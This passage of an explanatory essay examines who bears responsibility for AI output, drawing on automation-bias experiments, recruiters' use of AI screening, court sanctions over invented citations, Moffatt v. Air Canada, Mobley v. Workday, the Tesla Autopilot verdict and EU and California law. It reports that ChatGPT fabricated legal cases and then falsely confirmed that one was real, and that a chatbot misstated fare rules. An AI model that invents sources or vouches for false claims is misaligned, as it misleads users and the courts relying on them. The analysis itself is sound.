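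The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they can be vague, but not that they feel less responsible when they do.

Vague instructions can cause trouble for honest people too. In Tastemaker, the writer told Claude to do the safe version of her connector. Having to write rules for who could connect and how might have shown her that she didn't know what they should be.

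### Do people check more when they are accountable?

Researchers can study felt responsibility more directly through automation bias, because they can count the errors people let through. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts accountability with greater knowledge of AI, which doesn't reliably help. In a study of clinical software that RAND cites, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than novices or experts did.

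A later experiment with 52 students suggests the same. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues held pilots accountable in a flight simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel about as accountable as anyone can, since a serious mistake could kill them and their passengers. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made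 fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

Skitka found a similar link in the 1999 flight-simulator experiment. Afterwards, the students who had used the aid reported how far it had let them "off-load" responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Those who reported more off-loading had missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. The analysis included only 39 students, and some may have described the aid this way because they had noticed how much they relied on it.

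Sharing a job with other people can have the same effect. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If calling AI an agent leads people to think of it as a colleague who is also keeping watch, they might relax in the same way.

### Would a different word change how people check?

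The idea is that calling an AI an agent makes its user feel less responsible, so the user checks less carefully and more errors get through. None of the experiments above tests this whole sequence. Epstein and colleagues varied the description but asked bystanders whom they blamed. Köbis and colleagues varied how people gave instructions and measured cheating. The flight experiments measured errors but did not vary the description of the aid. In a 2019 thesis reviewing research on accountability, Wilkins found surprisingly little on how it works between people and automation.

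In a driving experiment by Waytz and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues describe, people who thought of a simulated self-driving car as more human-like trusted it more. One of the cars had a name and a human voice. But the experiment measured trust, and people can trust a system while still watching it.

Researchers could test the whole sequence by giving all participants the same AI and the same contracts with planted errors, and telling half of them that the AI is a drafting tool and the other half that it is a drafting agent. They would then ask participants how responsible they felt for the contracts, time their reading and count the errors they caught.

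Whether people check AI more carefully when it is called a tool or an agent may depend on which tools and agents those words bring to mind. A manager normally reads a new employee's work before sending it to a client, but people rarely redo a calculator's sums. People who think of the AI as a junior colleague might therefore check it more than people who think of it as a calculator, even if they feel less responsible for its mistakes. People who think of it as an experienced colleague might hardly check it at all.

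### Recruiters who feel in control

Interviews with 22 American recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* suggest that feeling responsible is not enough to make people check AI's work. Nearly all said they made the hiring decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks. One used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15 per cent it approved. She still felt in control because, she said, "I am still the responsible one", and the bot would do only what she told it to.

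She thought of the AI as a tool and herself as responsible for it, as Bryson would recommend, yet she barely checked its choices. She also took her responsibility as evidence that she was in control. On Matthias's account, control has to come first, because it is what makes it fair to hold her responsible.

Other recruiters let AI shape decisions that they regarded as their own. One said that his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions". But the team used Gemini, Google's AI model, to transcribe conversations with hiring managers and pick out the themes, and used AI to write interview questions and scoring schemes. Whoever writes the questions and scoring schemes has a good deal of influence over who gets hired. Another recruiter passed AI summaries of his interviews to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. The researchers call AI an "invisible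 architect" of these decisions.

Mistakes in this kind of work are easy to miss. The inappropriate item in the unreviewed scoring scheme was seventh on the list, and nobody noticed it. Screening errors can be even harder to spot, because a good applicant the software rejects never meets the recruiter. One recruiter said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom her AI filtered out, because she trusted it.

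The recruiters may sometimes have been right to trust their software. The study relied on the recruiters' accounts and had no independent measure of how often AI made a mistake or changed who got the job. The researchers also contacted only people who already used generative AI, and few of them took part.

Some of the recruiters hadn't really chosen to use AI. One said her company's goals for the next year included using more of it in every department. If a rejected applicant complained, the recruiter could end up in a moral crumple zone, answering for a tool her managers had told her to use. Feeling in control might make this more likely, since a recruiter who insists that every decision is hers will find it hard to blame the software later.

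Mosier and colleagues found that the people who made fewer errors felt accountable for how they used the automation, which is more specific than feeling responsible for the result. This suggests that a manager might do better by asking each recruiter to show which of the AI's rejections she had reviewed and why she agreed with them. This would take more work, but it would be hard to do without looking at some of the applications.

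### What the two framings leave out

Calling an AI a tool rightly implies that some person or company must answer for what it does. The label becomes unfair when people assume that the user must be the one responsible. Lovable assumed this when it said that configuration was ultimately the creator's responsibility, although many of its customers use it because they can't write software. The word "tool" can also suggest that the work needs no particular competence, as the American unions' ruling on welders did.

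Tastemaker's creator was partly responsible for the open registration route. She launched the connector without asking an engineer to review the finished code, and her users had no say in that decision. But she couldn't have found the fault by inspecting the code herself. Anthropic had no reason to know about her app, but it could foresee that people with no security training would ask Claude to build similar software, and it could test how often Claude left such routes open. A company that can find a fault by testing has a stronger duty to look for it than a customer who wouldn't recognise it.

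Agent language, unlike tool language, conveys that an AI may do things nobody asked for, which gives users a reason to supervise it. But people may also use agent language as an excuse. When Moltbook's founder said that AI had made his network a reality, he was claiming credit for a new way of working. He could have used the same sentence as a defence after Wiz got into his database, even though he himself had decided to open the site to the public. Epstein and colleagues found that agent language reduced the responsibility assigned to the person using the AI and increased the technologist's share. Such a defence might therefore work for a user, but less well for the company that made the AI.

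A company can also advertise its product as an agent that does the whole job, then call it a tool when the job goes wrong. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who acts on another's behalf, and in that sense calling an AI an agent need not excuse the person who gave it the task.

A more useful way to assign blame is to ask who could have known about the risk and prevented the harm with reasonable effort. Often more than one party could have. For example, a hospital can measure how often its doctors miss growths without the software, and the software's maker can measure how often the software fails to mark them. An individual doctor sees too few patients to measure either rate well.

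Whether people can check a tool's output also affects how well accountability works as a remedy. It made sense to hold the students in the flight experiments accountable for the aid's errors because they had reliable gauges to check it against. Tastemaker's author had nothing similar to check the code against. Making her more accountable would not have helped her read it, though it might have persuaded her to pay somebody who could.

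## What courts and legislators have decided about responsibility

A lawyer who gets a court decision from a chatbot can find out within minutes whether it exists, and courts have shown little patience with lawyers who don't check. They have been more sympathetic to a customer who believed an airline's chatbot. In a case over a fatal crash, one jury divided the blame between the driver and the company that made his car.

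### The lawyer who signs

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would get around the time limit, and ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief in March 2023.

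According to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), LoDuca read the brief for "flow" and large grammatical errors but didn't look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Schwartz searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, ChatGPT answered that it was.

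Schwartz made a stubborn commission error, following the machine despite having evidence that it was wrong. LoDuca was trusting a colleague, so his mistake was not automation bias. He could have missed any junior lawyer's bad research in the same way.

When the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They looked like court opinions, with docket numbers, real judges' names and detailed facts. But anyone who read them would have become suspicious, because *Varghese* begins as a claim about a man's death and turns into one about an overbooked flight, and another decision cites itself as a precedent.

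The duty the lawyers broke comes from Rule 11 of the US federal court rules. Anyone who signs or otherwise presents a paper to the court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This applies whether she, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the paper. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he said the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

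A signature identifies whom the court can hold responsible for a filing, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked it. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury after reviewing only the style. In a later New York case, described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. One of the papers contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated these signs of AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned a duty he could not delegate.

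### Counting the invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a public list of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations. The list leaves out invented material that nobody noticed, and it can't show how often AI invents cases because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

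Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but a court can expect less of them because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances.

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI and doesn't think invented citations are a major problem.

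The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the list late. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October. The list grew by 150 in the next six weeks but contained only 117 cases for the entire fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. More may turn up. Courts also rule weeks or months after a lawyer files a brief, so this autumn's decisions partly reflect the tools people used in the spring.

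Vaquill counted 4 entries involving American lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 through mid-October. The number could have risen because more lawyers use AI, because judges and opponents now look for fakes, or both.

Switching to a product made for lawyers doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research systems designed to draw on real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Current versions may hallucinate less.

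### What the penalties reward

Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names ChatGPT had used in the fake opinions. He stressed that the record would have looked very different if they had told the truth in March, when Avianca first said it couldn't find the cases, instead of waiting until 25 May.

Later courts have also looked closely at how lawyers respond when someone questions a citation. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a severe recent example, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, he replied with another false citation, then filed a proposed brief with one more. The judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case.

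By contrast, the defence lawyer in *Mercante v. Tarzia* withdrew a citation to an invented case when the other side challenged it, and admitted he hadn't checked what his AI tool had found. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that he had broken Rule 11, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, but that the judge imposed no sanction. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct. The court sanctioned two of them but not the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

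| Case | What the lawyers did after the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Stood by the cases for more than two months | $5,000 fine |
| *Flycatcher* | Filed more invented cases | Client lost; lawyer must pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs |
| *Mercante* | Withdrew the case and admitted the failure to check | Warning, no sanction |
| Delaware, local lawyer | Took responsibility | No sanction |
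| *Lnu v. Blanche*, as Vaquill reports it | Corrected the brief without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The table may make honesty look more decisive than it was, because *Mercante* involved one invented case and *Flycatcher* more than 14. It is still sensible to give lawyers a reason to own up, since a quick correction saves everyone time. But forgiving those who apologise does less to encourage checking, because a lawyer who plans to apologise if anyone notices an error has little to fear.

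The fines are also small compared with the cost of reading. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries that involve a lawyer and list a dollar figure. Suppose that reading 60 cited cases takes a lawyer ten hours, which she could otherwise bill at $300 an hour (both the hours and the rate are invented). Reading the cases would cost her $3,000 in lost billing, so if the fine were her only worry, she would break even only if she were otherwise certain to be fined that amount.

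A lawyer who files fake citations generated by AI could also lose the case, the client or her right to practise. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the biggest sums now come from opponents who ask the court to make the other side pay for the time they spent contesting fake citations. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. Opposing lawyers, who don't share the filing lawyer's trust in the tool, therefore have a reason to check every citation.

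The client, Affable Avenue, has the strongest complaint. It lost because its lawyer wouldn't check his work, not because the court rejected its defence. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite errors in their briefs because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Judges also sign work that looks finished. In Mississippi, a law clerk used generative AI on a draft order in a case about teaching diversity in public schools. The court issued the order with a non-existent appeal decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the district court called these errors "clerical". In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. It wrote that the district court, or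 "being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. The sarcasm works only because everyone knows the judge is responsible for the order, whoever drafted it.

### Defects that a citation search misses

An invented case is unusually easy to detect for a hidden error. Anyone can type the citation into a free search page, and one service for software developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations. These checks work no matter who or what wrote the brief. A new state court rule quoted by UNC Law Library goes slightly further, requiring verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and "are accurately cited".

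Hicks sets out four kinds of mistake in AI legal work, and only the first is this easy to catch:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation search |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading it carefully |
| A later court overturned the case | A service that tracks what later courts did, usually by subscription |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

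In research that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If better tools stop inventing cases before they stop making these mistakes, it will take a skilled lawyer to find a growing share of the remaining errors.

AI review can also give lawyers false confidence. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 invented cases remained. Having one model check another worked for Tastemaker, but here a search of court records would have been far more reliable than another AI review.

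Rule 11 deals less well with these subtler mistakes. As Judge Castel noted, a court can't punish a lawyer under this part of the rule merely for getting the law wrong. That is reasonable, since lawyers would otherwise be afraid to make novel arguments. But it means that courts are strictest about the defect that is easiest to detect. A client may never learn that their lawyer approved a weak but genuine-looking argument.

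### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. An answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website stated that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because it did not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

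In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, said something untrue or misleading, and was negligent in saying it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company must take reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

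Moffatt accepted a chatbot's answer without checking it, as Schwartz did, though one click would have shown the correct answer. Rivers still thought the reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website less than another. Moffatt also had no equivalent of a lawyer's professional duty to check what she tells a court. The law therefore puts the burden of checking on the airline, which also knew its own fare rules.

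The decision against Air Canada carries little legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case and never supplied the contract terms it relied on, so a company that prepared better might have a stronger defence. But the basic reasoning is hard to fault. If an airline could avoid responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes, it would save money by using chatbots to replace staff, whose mistakes it has to pay for.

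### When a software company is an employer's agent

In law, an agent, such as an estate agent, acts on behalf of a principal, who is generally responsible for what the agent does within its authority. So even if the chatbot had been Air Canada's agent, that wouldn't have helped the airline much. People also call an AI system an agent when it carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, but that name doesn't make it a legal person that a customer could sue.

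*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, concerns agents in the legal sense. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

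American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Workday argued that it only supplies a tool and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if Mobley's account was right, employers had let Workday's software decide whom to reject, which is a traditional part of hiring. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which sorts applicants only as the employer instructs.

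She also described a gap that would exist if software companies could never be agents. A vendor could secretly design its product to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers could use it without knowing. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, and nobody could sue the vendor, which did. This resembles the responsibility gap that Matthias worried about, except that here a person is plainly to blame and the difficulty is finding a law that applies to them.

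The agent in this theory is Workday the company, not its software. Employers can still be liable for their own hiring even if Workday is their agent. The test depends on what the software does, so it wouldn't matter if a recruiter felt in control, as most of those interviewed in *Resume-ing Control* did.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The two rulings let Mobley try to prove that the software discriminates and that Workday was in fact an agent, but they decided neither question.

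### Tesla and the name Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

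McGee accepted that he was at fault and settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash, because he took his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to make them pay attention and gave them an exaggerated idea of what it could do.

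In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

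The victims' lawyers told the jury that the name "Autopilot" suggested a car that could drive itself, while Tesla pointed to its warnings that the driver must stay alert. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The jurors made no separate finding about the name, so the verdict doesn't show that a more modest name would have changed the result. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator found Tesla's use of the name misleading, and Tesla has since dropped it from its marketing there.

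The division of fault holds the driver partly responsible without making him a moral crumple zone. It also fits the evidence that drivers' attention slips under partial automation, which a manufacturer can expect and design for. Another jury, though, might divide the fault differently on the same facts.

### California removes one excuse

A California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

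The law bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Suppose a Tastemaker user had lost money through the open registration route and sued both Tastemaker's author and Anthropic in California. Neither could use that defense, but the user would still have to show that one of them had been negligent or had broken some other legal duty. Anthropic could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the author was more to blame, and the author could argue that she had taken reasonable care.

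If everyone had taken reasonable care, the user might still get nothing. AB 316 therefore addresses Nissenbaum's concern that people would use an AI as a scapegoat, but it doesn't fully address Matthias's. It is also unclear how often the defence it forbids would have succeeded, since Air Canada tried a similar one where no statute barred it and lost.

### The European rule that names automation bias

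Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking exams and helping judges to interpret the law. A contract-writing chatbot or a coding assistant usually isn't high-risk, so the rule doesn't cover most of the finished-looking work that ordinary people now produce with AI.

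The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias". Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

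Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards, judging by Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan, who followed bad advice despite warnings or training. The power to disregard a recommendation is useful only to someone who can tell when it is wrong. Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. For most uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the second person may check less carefully if she expects the first to be careful.

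The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until those dates, companies don't have to comply with Article 14, though they can use it as a guide.

### Software as a product

The AI Act regulates companies, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume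 it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a tenant who loses her deposit because a chatbot's letter got the law wrong needs another basis for a claim. So does a customer whose private information leaks from a badly built app, unless the leak also causes damage the directive covers. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is also exempt.

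For physical harm, though, the directive is better for victims than the rule in the Tesla case. The Miami jury's division of fault meant Tesla had to pay only a third of the compensation. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate a bystander in full even if a third party, such as a careless driver, helped cause the damage. The manufacturer can then try to recover some of the money from the driver. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award, so a driver who was hurt because he wasn't watching the road might get less than the person he hit.
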